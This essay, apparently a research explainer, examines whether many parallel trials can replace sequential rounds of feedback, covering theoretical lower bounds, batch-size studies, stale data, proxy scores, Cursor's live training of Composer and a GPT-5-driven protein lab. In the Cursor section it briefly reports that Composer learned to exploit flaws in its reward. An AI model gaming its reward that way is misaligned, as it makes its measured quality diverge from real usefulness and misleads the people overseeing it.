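In the more interesting case, each junction in a series is connected to the next by a short route and another twice as long. The chain can look up only the starting point and nodes that earlier lookups have returned. With a thousand such stages and short routes of ten links, the theorem implies that a chain of 24,000 lookups fails with probability below one in 100 million. A chain of 12,000 lookups is long enough to follow the shortest path, which has 10,000 links, but to reach the end it would have to guess the short route correctly at far more than half of the junctions. Its chance of being right exceeds 50% by at most about one in ten trillion.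 Getting two answers in three right by voting would take more than 10^24 of these shorter chains.

The lookup assumption simplifies how language models reason. Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small models on the task and tested existing reasoning models, and found ranges in which making the chain slightly shorter required far more chains to compensate. They also have a proof that doesn't use the lookup assumption, but it covers only chains of constant length and relies on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

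The gap is so large partly because voting combines the short chains' answers without pooling what each chain found. In the two-path network, a team could look up all 200 or so nodes at once and pool the results to get the complete map. Pooling helps less in the network with junctions, where nobody can look up a node before someone has found it. A team exploring every route together would still need 10,000 rounds of lookups to reach the destination.

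### Waiting for thought and waiting for the world

How much these results matter for a slow search depends on what each step has to wait for. In the network task, the model's prompt contains the full list of links, so the model can work out each step without waiting for outside results. At a hundred steps a second, a chain of 24,000 steps takes four minutes. If each step were a business decision whose result took a week to arrive, the same chain would take 460 years.

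A search doesn't need another round for its next step if someone with all the results so far and unlimited time to think could work that step out. A Sudoku, for example, contains all the information needed to solve it, however long that takes. But thinking can't show whether customers will renew a subscription if the existing data contains no evidence about it.

Serial computation can run between rounds at machine speed, so it adds little to a delay of weeks or years. Even if the Serial Scaling Hypothesis is correct, the need for serial computation would do little to slow a search whose results take two years, because the generator can do that computation during those two years. The bounds that apply to slow searches are those for convex functions, submodular functions and grids, since they count only rounds of measurement and ignore computing time.

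Some searches that would otherwise need many rounds can be shortened by adding trials if the operator measures the right things. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that an operator can learn an entire network in one round, using a number of queries proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and then calculate the best way to divide it. The general submodular problem needs many rounds because the function could be any function with diminishing returns, whereas a network has a limited number of possible links.

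A good simulator has a similar effect, since a generator that can predict a trial's result doesn't have to wait for it. But the simulator can supply only what its makers already know or can deduce, which fits Reed's doubts about simulation.

### Tasks with many stages

Many real-world searches are for a *policy*, a rule for choosing a series of actions in which each action changes the situation for the next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system searches for a policy by learning from the rewards its actions bring. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a case much like a product with millions of users, where collecting data from a deployed policy is quick but replacing the policy is slow because each new version has to pass internal tests.

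Suppose a task has L stages, d numbers describe each situation and action, and each deployment can run m trials. Huang, Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of deployments needed is at least on the order of

L / log_d(m × L).

For a hundred stages, ten descriptive numbers and a million trials per deployment, the bound is about 13 deployments, ignoring constants. A trillion trials per deployment would reduce it only to about seven. These figures assume that the operator can randomly assign different policies to different users. If everyone has to get the same fixed policy, the bound rises to the order of d × L, or about a thousand deployments. Trying many policies at once therefore helps a lot, but it can't reduce the number of deployments to a constant unless there are exponentially many trials, in which case one deployment could be enough.

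A search can't learn about a late stage until its policies get through the early ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a long medical treatment. If the first stage doesn't work, patients drop out, and the doctors learn little about the later stages. The same is true of the video game Breakout, where a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Each deployment lets the search learn about a few more stages.

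*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) shows that a search can still need several rounds even when it can examine any situation directly and gets exact answers. For the problems constructed in the paper, the number of rounds has to grow at least as fast as log log d, where d is the problem's dimension. That is only about four rounds when d is a million, but it is a lower bound, and the true number could be much higher.

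### Learning the short version first

A task with many stages is harder to learn when the only reward comes at the end. For example, if a model must get 20 steps right to earn the reward, and gets each one right half the time, only about one attempt in a million earns it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that for some problems, learning from final outcomes takes exponentially more trials than learning from a reward at every step.

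Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, avoid most of this cost with a *curriculum*. They train a model on tasks with one step, then two, then three, and reward only the final answer each time. When the model starts on a new length, it already gets the earlier steps right, so a good share of its attempts reach the new step. In their simplified analysis, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to the number of steps with a curriculum. For a 20-step task and a final success rate of 50%, the model has to reach about 96.5% on each step before moving on, and the formula gives batches on the order of 30 attempts instead of a million. (The analysis assumes that each step depends on a separate skill as well as a shared one, and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps.)

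Motwani and colleagues tested this on a small language model by linking school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of chains of five problems. The curriculum raised this to 9.8%. With the same amount of computing, training only on chains of five lowered it to 1.5%, and training on a mixture of all lengths from the start lowered it to zero. The mixture contained the same kinds of problem as the curriculum, so the order made the difference.

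A curriculum replaces one enormous round with a series of small ones, as the bands of rising antibiotic doses did for bacteria. It may suit slow searches well, because short versions of a task often give results sooner. A shop owner can learn within a day whether customers buy a product, but needs years to learn whether the business lasts. The short version has to be part of the long one, though, and the owner may learn little about surviving a recession from a first sale.

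Choosing practice problems according to a model's current mistakes can also greatly reduce the amount of hard-to-obtain data that training needs. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which an automatic checker marks the model's answers and a teacher writes out full solutions only for problems the model gets wrong. Each round fixes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds and the number of worked solutions both grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate. Without this selection, the number of solutions grows in proportion to 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the logarithm is about 7, while 1/ε is 1,000. The checker still has to mark a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, so the method saves time only if the checker is fast.

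### How typical are the worst cases?

The lower bounds above all describe the hardest problems of their kind, and ordinary problems may be much easier. Liu and colleagues concede that an inherently serial problem may have mostly easy instances, and that a quick approximate answer may be good enough. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) observes that real applications of learning from past data often perform far better than worst-case bounds indicate. It gives the example of driving, where the same variables describe the car on a highway and in a city, but the highway is much more predictable. Engineers also tune machines with more than ten settings without making the 10^15 measurements in the ten-dial grid example, so the functions they face can't be the worst ones.

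This objection is right about the exact numbers of rounds, since the submodular bound doesn't show that a real search will take 12,500. It is less convincing about why rounds are needed. The hard functions don't depend on an opponent who studies the search and sets traps for it. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, choose the hidden directions at random. Their functions are hard because the search can't get later information until it has used earlier information, and the same thing happens in medical treatments, in Breakout, and in programs that crash before reaching their later steps. Training at full length also failed on the chained mathematics problems, which were easy and not designed to defeat parallel training.

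Problems of this kind differ mainly in how far a single round can reach. Suppose a task has L stages, a candidate gets through each unfamiliar stage with probability p, and one success is enough to learn how to pass a stage. Among N candidates, the luckiest gets through about ln N / ln(1/p) new stages, so the search takes about

L × ln(1/p) / ln N

rounds. With a million candidates, a hundred stages and p = 1/1,000, each round gets through two new stages and the search takes 50 rounds. Doubling the number of candidates saves fewer than three of them. If the generator is good enough to pass each new stage half the time, a round of the same size gets through 20 stages, and the search takes five.

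## Can millions of users make up for noisy and delayed feedback?

Real measurements contain random error, which the earlier calculation for the thousand ads left out. If each ad is shown a thousand times, its measured click rate has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, while the ads' true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Luck therefore affects which ad comes first more than quality does. If the errors are roughly normal, the winner's true click rate should be about 2.27%, not the 2.65% expected with exact measurement.

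Averaging reduces random error, because the average of n independent trials has 1/√n times the error of a single trial. But an operator with a fixed number of users pays for this precision with breadth. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of σ and each measurement has a standard error of ε, keeping the top scorer gains about

(expected best of N) × σ² / √(σ² + ε²).

The table shows what a million showings can achieve. (The last row comes from a direct calculation, since single showings are far from normal.)

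| Ads tested | Showings of each | Expected true click rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.30% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.41% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.02% |

Testing about a hundred ads works best here. A hundred million showings, split among some 3,000 ads, would raise the winner's rate to about 2.66%. Under the earlier assumptions about variations on a winner, two rounds of a million showings each would reach about 2.8%, so adding a second round helps more than having a hundred times as many users in the first.

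### Small improvements and biased scores

Suppose 60% of customers renew a subscription, and a new version of the product would raise that to 60.5%. With n customers on each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n). That is 0.69 percentage points with 10,000 customers per version, too large to detect the improvement reliably, but 0.07 points with a million, which is small enough. For the improvement to equal three standard errors, each version needs about 173,000 customers. If the improvement were a tenth as large, each would need 17.3 million.

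Averaging does not reduce *bias*, an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. Suppose the new version lowers the share of customers who want to stay by half a percentage point, but also hides the cancel button, which adds a full point to renewals. Renewals rise by half a point although the product is worse. With 10,000 customers per version, the worse version shows the higher renewal rate in about 76% of tests. With a million per version, it does so in practically every test, so the larger test makes the operator more certain of the wrong answer.

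### When larger batches stop saving steps

A company that trains a model on feedback uses averaging to decide how to change the model's weights, rather than to pick a winner from a list. Each example suggests a direction of change, called a *gradient*, and the training program averages the gradients from a *batch* of examples before taking one step. A larger batch gives a more accurate direction. If every step needs new feedback from users, each step adds to the depth.

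McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far larger batches can replace steps. They define a *noise scale*, which in its simplest form is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With a batch of size B, the best possible step improves the model by

(largest possible improvement) / (1 + noise scale / B).

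Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is far below the noise scale, but adds almost nothing when B is far above it. Even an exact gradient gives the best direction only at the model's current parameters. The gradient changes as the parameters change, so a step that is too long overshoots.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given level of performance:

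(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the number of steps needed with unlimited examples, and E_min is the number of examples needed with unlimited steps. The *critical batch size* is E_min/S_min, and their model predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. The table uses an S_min of 1,000 and an E_min of a million, so the critical batch size is 1,000.

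| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 1 billion |

At first, larger batches cut the number of steps from 101,000 to 11,000 while using only 9% more examples. The last increase in the table multiplies the number of examples by 91 but saves only 99 steps. The remaining thousand steps would take seven months if each had to wait five hours for feedback, and 19 years if each had to wait a week, however many users the company had.

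McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of images for a standard image-recognition task to millions of time steps for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew during training, so a batch size that is wasteful at the start can be efficient later.

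### Newer measurements of the limit

The evidence for the general shape of this trade-off is stronger than the evidence that the noise scale can predict it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from various points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens (word fragments) at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the result. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

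Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model while doubling the batch size two times as the critical size grew. This run did slightly better than the original, with 43% fewer steps. Large developers set similar schedules by hand. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the batch grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and from 16 million to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

Whether the noise scale overestimates or underestimates the critical batch size seems to depend on the task. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 433 training runs and found that the noise scale tended to be too high for classifying images and too low for generating text and images. Among models with the same performance, both quantities depended little on model size, so a developer can estimate the useful batch size from a smaller model.

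These studies mostly concern learning from fixed data, whereas learning from users is closer to reinforcement learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. From 512 to 8,192 answers per batch, the model learned about equally fast per answer, so a batch 16 times as large needed roughly a sixteenth as many updates. This no longer held at 16,384 answers or more. Even for smaller batches, it depended on raising the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, as the batch grew. When the researchers doubled the batch but left the learning rate unchanged, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same level.

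An operator with slow feedback might want to split each round's data into several updates. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Clocks* with a small mathematics model that was updated eight times per round. Above a critical round size, the model again needed more answers to make the same progress, and that size fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000 as the learning rate rose tenfold. An operator who raises the learning rate to save time therefore benefits less from large rounds.

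Larger rounds didn't postpone failure either. Without a standard safeguard that limits how much each round can change the model, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers, whether a round contained 512 answers or 4,096. The researchers attribute this to both models having drifted about equally far by then. They recommend starting with small rounds and switching to larger ones before the collapse. The best schedules for bandit searches also start small.

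### Overlapping rounds and stale data

Having more users can reduce noise, up to a point. Delay is harder to fix, because a million customers take as long as one to show whether they will renew after a year. Weekly updates based on year-old results don't shorten that wait, just as weekly batches didn't help much with a two-year outcome. They also mean that each result describes a version that is 52 updates out of date.

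Language-model training has the same problem on a scale of minutes or hours. Some answers take much longer to generate than others, so developers let training continue while the slower ones finish. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates the trainer made before the copy of the model that writes answers received the new weights. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. With 16 updates on old answers, each update could be only about a sixteenth as large as a single update on fresh ones.

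At the limit of stability, then, 16 small updates move the model about as far as one large update, so overlapping them gains little. If the same rule held for our yearly outcome, 52 weekly updates would achieve about as much as one annual update. But that is a big extrapolation from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Many training runs also stay well below the stability limit, where extra updates can still help.

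A short lag may do almost no harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for overlapped training, reports that on problems of equal difficulty, answers from a model one version out of date were correct as often as answers from the current model. The older model's answers were correct less often overall, 55.6% of the time against 58.9%, because harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more likely to finish after an update.

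Longer lags slow learning. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model improved more slowly at first when training allowed older answers, and most slowly when they could be eight updates old. Part of the lag came from finished answers waiting in a queue, because the model wrote them faster than the trainer could use them. The researchers discarded some of the surplus, preferring to drop the stalest answers. The model then performed as well as it did when writing and training did not overlap, with 47% less computing time. A company with millions of users may likewise have more feedback than it can use, and may do better by discarding some of it.

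The saving in that experiment came from using machines that would otherwise have stood idle, not from earlier results. Stale data does less harm when the operator chooses from a fixed list, because a year-old result for an ad still applies to it if customers haven't changed.

### Early scores in place of late outcomes

People usually avoid a long delay by using a proxy score. A subscription company can measure how often customers use the product in their first week instead of waiting to see whether they renew.

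Several quick rounds of selection on a weak proxy can appear to beat one slow round on the real outcome. Suppose the proxy's correlation with the outcome is 0.3 and both are normally distributed. Picking the best of a million candidates by the outcome itself takes two years and gains 4.86 standard deviations. Picking by the proxy gains 0.3 × 4.86, or about 1.46 standard deviations, in the real outcome, so four weekly rounds would gain about 5.8.

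The calculation assumes that the correlation stays at 0.3 while the search raises the proxy. For example, customers who invite friends in their first week may be more likely to renew because they like the product. If the company selects versions that pester everyone to invite friends, invitations will stop indicating that people like the product. A company that measures only the proxy can't detect this change.

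Testing many candidates in parallel can help find a better proxy for the final outcome. An operator can run one slow round with many varied candidates, record dozens of early signals, and see which ones were predictive. With enough candidates, this gives a precise estimate of how well each signal predicts the outcome. The operator can then run many quick rounds scored by a proxy fitted from these signals, and check the proxy with a second slow round. This works only for candidates that resemble those in the original round.

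How much a proxy is worth also depends on the number of trials. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied a *critic*, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a situation partway through a task. Its predictions are less noisy than final results but can be systematically wrong. They approximate how well an average over B attempts matches the true direction of improvement by

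c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν measures noise and c measures freedom from bias. A value of 1 means a perfect match. As B grows, the noise term disappears and the match approaches c, which no number of further attempts can raise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that relying on a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while final results give c = 1 and ν = 10,000. With a hundred attempts, the critic's match is 0.57 and the match from final results is 0.10. The two are equal at about 17,500 attempts. With a million, the match from final results reaches 0.995, while the critic's stays at about 0.8.

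In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that methods with a critic generally led when batches were small, but methods using only final results often caught up as batches grew. Longer tasks required larger batches for this to happen. In a simulated pendulum task with five actions per attempt, using only final results beat relying heavily on a critic at batch sizes of 4 and above. With 25 actions this took a batch of 256, and with 200 actions it took 65,536.

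Feedback on long tasks is noisy because a single result is used to judge many decisions. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* isolated this effect with tasks that required the same reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. Greater length alone made training unstable, and splitting tasks into subgoals or combining several actions into one made it more stable. A company with millions of users can average away more of this noise than a small one, so it has less need for a proxy measure to reduce noise, but it still needs a proxy if the final results take years.

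### Trials that affect one another

The 1/√n rule holds only if the trials are independent, as McCandlish and colleagues note for training examples. Suppose a news event makes all users slightly more or less likely to buy this week, so that any two users' purchases have a correlation of 0.001. The average over a million users is then only as precise as an average over about a thousand independent ones. If the operator tests two versions in the same week, the event affects both and mostly cancels out, but it doesn't when the operator compares this round's winner with last round's.

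Users can also affect one another directly. If half the sellers in a marketplace with 1,000 buyers get a new style of ad, and the new ads attract 550 of the buyers while the old ones attract 450, the test shows a 22% improvement. But when every seller has the new style, the same 1,000 buyers make the same 1,000 purchases, so total sales don't rise. A test with a billion buyers would show the same 22%. In a social network, a test can instead underestimate a feature's value, because people with a better messaging feature may write more to friends who lack it, and those friends then use the app more too.

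An operator can reduce both problems by giving whole cities the same version. But then 50 million users in 200 cities provide only 200 trials. If sales growth varies among cities with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 100 cities has a standard error of 0.28 points, and adding more users within those cities won't reduce it much. Millions of users may provide a lot of evidence about the wording of a button but very little about a price that competitors will respond to. Patel's example of elections is an extreme case because all the voters produce one result.

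### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's live training of its coding model, Composer, has unusually favorable conditions on all these points. The model edits programs for its users, and Jackson and colleagues describe how the company turns their reactions into training. Each cycle has these steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Convert users' reactions into rewards.
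3. Calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights, and update them.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. Release it to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The company also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it finds users much harder to simulate than computers, and training on real users removes the error that simulating them introduces.

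Jackson and colleagues give separate reasons for large scale and high speed. The rewards are noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress. Because the cycle is short, all or nearly all of the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the results on Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Changes this small can be detected only with a lot of data. For example, if users sent dissatisfied follow-ups after a tenth of their exchanges, and the 3.13% is a relative change, detecting it at three standard errors would take about 160,000 exchanges per version.

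The loop collects an enormous amount of feedback in each cycle and can run up to 1,750 cycles a year, so its success is not evidence that many users can replace frequent rounds. Jackson and colleagues don't report a version with the same users and weekly updates, which would help separate their effects.

The speed also depends on scoring edits early. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but it may take months to tell whether the edit was good for the software. The reward also has flaws, some of which Composer learned to exploit.

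Cursor expects this feedback to slow down as coding agents take on longer tasks in the background, because they may return to the user only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect fewer but clearer reactions, because the user will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Cursor is adapting the loop to this change.

Clearer judgments still don't show which step caused a failure. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a missing tool among hundreds of correct calls barely changes the final reward. For a later model, the company therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. This feedback gives precise information about one step without needing more users,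 but someone has to know what the model should have done.

### Six rounds in a robotic laboratory

Cursor's loop could run nearly 900 rounds in six months. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran six in the same time when they used the language model GPT-5 to search for a recipe that would produce a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, a robotic laboratory tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

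*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes what each round achieved. Cost here is per liter of the mixture, and yield is grams of protein per liter.

| Round | Mixtures tested | Result compared with earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | Starting point, designed without any data |
| 2 | 1,656 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 3,586 | Lower cost, higher yield |
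| 4 | 3,211 | Large improvement in both |
| 5 | 4,244 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 7,809 | Similar cost, large increase in yield |

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. The cheapest final recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per liter. The rounds in the table add up to 28,008 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates. They and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also give a headline figure of 36,000 mixtures on about 580 plates.

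Feedback probably helped, since the second round lowered the cost with less than a quarter as many mixtures as the first. But the improvements can't all come from feedback. Before the fourth round, which brought the largest improvement, the researchers improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements, and the paper that described the previous record. Nobody tested a single round of 28,000 mixtures with all these advantages, but it might have done well too.

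The laboratory also reduced noise without running more trials. It tested each mixture four times, and in the first round the four results sometimes varied by more than 40% of their average. After the staff changed some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, the typical variation fell to 17%. To get from 40% to 17% by averaging alone, the laboratory would have needed about 22 repeats of each mixture instead of four.

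Proxies saved time here too, with some loss of accuracy. The robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, which get less oxygen than the 2-milliliter tubes used for the record. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in the wells ranked fifth in the tubes, although its results in the wells varied widely. In the first three rounds, another language model also graded GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, so Smith and colleagues could not establish that the grading helped. The test protein was also a proxy for other proteins, and when the researchers tried one of the recipes on twelve more, only six yielded enough to show up in a standard laboratory test.

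The number of rounds was small mainly for reasons other than chemistry. Most of the reactions ran for about 20 hours, but a round took a month on average, and about 20 days in the last three rounds. With daily rounds, the laboratory could have tested the same 28,000 mixtures in six months at about two plates a day.

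## When language models do the search, does breadth or depth win?

Each round of the protein search took about a month, so repeating the whole search with more or fewer rounds was impractical. Researchers can compare different numbers of rounds in *program search*, where a language model writes candidate programs and an evaluator's scores guide later attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions this way.

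The evaluators are fast and mostly exact. A program typically runs for seconds, and on most tasks the same output always gets the same score. The experiments therefore can't show how well breadth or depth works when outcomes are slow or noisy.

### One budget, ten splits

Xing and colleagues gave small language models budgets of up to 512 calls, each producing one program. They divided each budget between parallel calls and sequential rounds in every way that powers of two allow, from best-of-N to a purely sequential search, and ran each split ten times. Each search began with a simple program, and in every round the model edited the best program so far.

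The experiments used three geometry tasks. In circle packing, a program fits 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the distance task, it places 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. In the triangle task, it places 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A score of 1 roughly matches the best published result. The table shows average scores for a model with 8 billion parameters.

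| Rounds × candidates per round | Circle packing | Distance task | Triangle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.339 |
| 64 × 8 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.549 |
| 128 × 4 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.550 |
| 256 × 2 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 0.678 |
| 512 × 1 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.644 |

The split between breadth and depth hardly matters for circle packing. On the distance task, the narrowest searches do worst, and the best split scores 0.960. On the triangle task, a single round does badly, but the differences among the other four splits could easily be due to chance, since their averages each have a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08.

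Xing and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. If V is the best score, then 1 − V is the remaining gap, and with natural logarithms

log(1 − V) = b₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

If c is zero, each doubling of breadth shrinks the gap by the same percentage, however many rounds there are. If c is negative, breadth and depth make each other more effective. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the distance task, b₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106, so doubling the breadth cuts the gap by 18% with one round and by 33% with 16 rounds. For circle packing, b₀ = −0.020, a = −0.602, b = −0.496 and c = −0.027, and this c is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These coefficients give the following gaps for a budget of 512.

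| Rounds × candidates per round | Circle packing | Distance task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| 16 × 32 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 512 × 1 | 0.023 | 0.151 |

The fit covers only scores below 0.97, so it describes near-record scores poorly. The measured gaps for circle packing were much smaller, 0.011 for one round and 0.003 for 512 rounds. On the distance task, the gaps were 0.056 for one round, 0.180 for 512 rounds and 0.040 for the best split, whose lead over one round could be luck. For a 14-billion-parameter model, however, more rounds raised the distance task score from 0.867 to 0.981, which is very unlikely to be luck.

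### The price of skipping rounds

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many candidates a single round would need to match many rounds. On the distance task, it would need about 7,800 candidates to match 16 rounds of 32, which is 15 times the budget. On circle packing, it would need about 1,900 candidates, or four times the budget, to match 512 rounds of one candidate. Estimates based on the measured gaps instead give factors of about 3 for the distance task and 13 for circle packing. On the triangle task, matching 512 rounds of one candidate would take about 40 times the budget based on the measured gaps and 1,400 times based on the formula. All of these figures extrapolate far beyond 512 candidates, and the differences between the two methods show how rough they are.

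Even so, replacing rounds with breadth takes far fewer extra candidates on the geometry tasks than in the idealized search, where every round builds on the last winner and variation never shrinks. In that search, a single round would need a number of candidates about 240 digits long to match 16 rounds of 32. The geometry tasks have a best possible score, so gains can't keep adding up, and one lucky program can get most of the way to that score at once.

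### Finding an approach and refining it

Xing and colleagues read the programs from individual runs to see why some succeeded and others got stuck. In circle packing, programs that placed the circles in fixed rows never scored above about 0.89. Programs that passed such a layout to a numerical optimizer reached about 1.0. In one run with a single candidate per round, the model first wrote an optimizer program in round 13, and the score reached 0.998 by round 24. In another, the model kept rewriting rows for 437 rounds, then tried an optimizer, and the score rose from 0.822 to 0.983.

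On the distance task, optimizers were usually the wrong choice. The best approach the model found places 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which takes about fifteen lines of code and scores 0.960. In several runs, the model adopted an optimizer program early and never switched to another approach. One of these runs reached 0.675 in round 8 and did not improve in the remaining 504 rounds. A working two-circle program would have replaced the optimizer program at any point, so the model evidently never wrote one while the optimizer program was in its prompt.

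Xing and colleagues' explanation is that each task has one family of programs that scores highly, and the model produces programs from that family more often on some tasks than on others. Where the right family is rare, breadth raises the chance that at least one candidate uses it before the search narrows to something worse. If one first attempt in 20 uses the right family, a first round of 32 has an 81% chance of including it, compared with 5% for a first round of one. They inferred this explanation from case studies and describe it as consistent with them, so it is plausible, but they did not measure the cause.

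The triangle task needs more refinement. The starting program scores zero, and one successful run produced only invalid programs for 42 rounds before it got a valid one. It then improved 13 more times and reached 0.951 in round 470. A rejected program does not replace the current best program, so the best program changed only 14 times in those 470 rounds. Most of the failed attempts could have run in parallel, which suggests that a wide search might need far fewer rounds than this narrow one.

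### Wide rounds with one incumbent

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, describe a search method called Hill Sampling. It keeps only the best program so far, asks the model for many edits to it at once, and adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well as the current program. They compared rounds of 64 edits with rounds of 512, using the same total number of programs. For circle packing, this meant 200 of the smaller rounds or 25 of the larger ones.

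The version with fewer, larger rounds showed no sign of doing worse. On Paul Erdős's problem about the overlap between two functions, the best results came from rounds of 512 and from a variant that also trained the model during the search. On circle packing, one of the three runs with rounds of 512 reached the top score. Three runs per method are too few to rule out a small loss, but an operator who has to wait for each round would gladly accept one in order to run one-eighth as many rounds.

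With 512 programs per round, Hill Sampling also set a record for circle packing among published methods in round 14, after about 7,200 programs and less than five hours on eight GPUs. The speed is more impressive than the improvement over the previous record, which was only about three parts in a billion. The best score was no lower when the model had no starting program or expert advice.

Rounds did matter for circle packing. Results were clearly worse when Beck and colleagues generated the same number of programs by editing only the original code, without ever switching to a better program. But for a problem about sums and differences of sets of integers, editing only the original did as well as Hill Sampling, and both reached about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program limited the search to integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may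 be in the millions. A different model, with no starting program and a hint about sparse sets, reached 99%.

Beck and colleagues also tried several ways to keep more variety in the search for the Erdős problem. One divided the 512 candidates into 64 groups of eight that developed separately for four rounds before merging, and others prompted the model with a mixture of good and dissimilar programs. These versions did worse than keeping a single incumbent. Extra variety may be less useful when each round is already wide enough to include several approaches. The narrow searches of Xing and colleagues lacked that breadth to protect them against a bad early choice.

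### Searches with no selection between rounds

Most program-search systems are much more complicated than Hill Sampling. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one of them, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods. *Independent sampling* generates every program from the same prompt and keeps the best, so it has a depth of one. *Conditioned sampling* works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

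They gave each method $20 of model calls on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. The simple methods can generate and test many programs at the same time, so they took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because ShinkaEvolve also mixes cheaper models with stronger ones and often edits parts of a program instead of rewriting it. Either choice may have helped or hurt. Gideoni and colleagues also had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Still, each run went through 500 to 800 generations, and the results give little sign that so many generations helped much.

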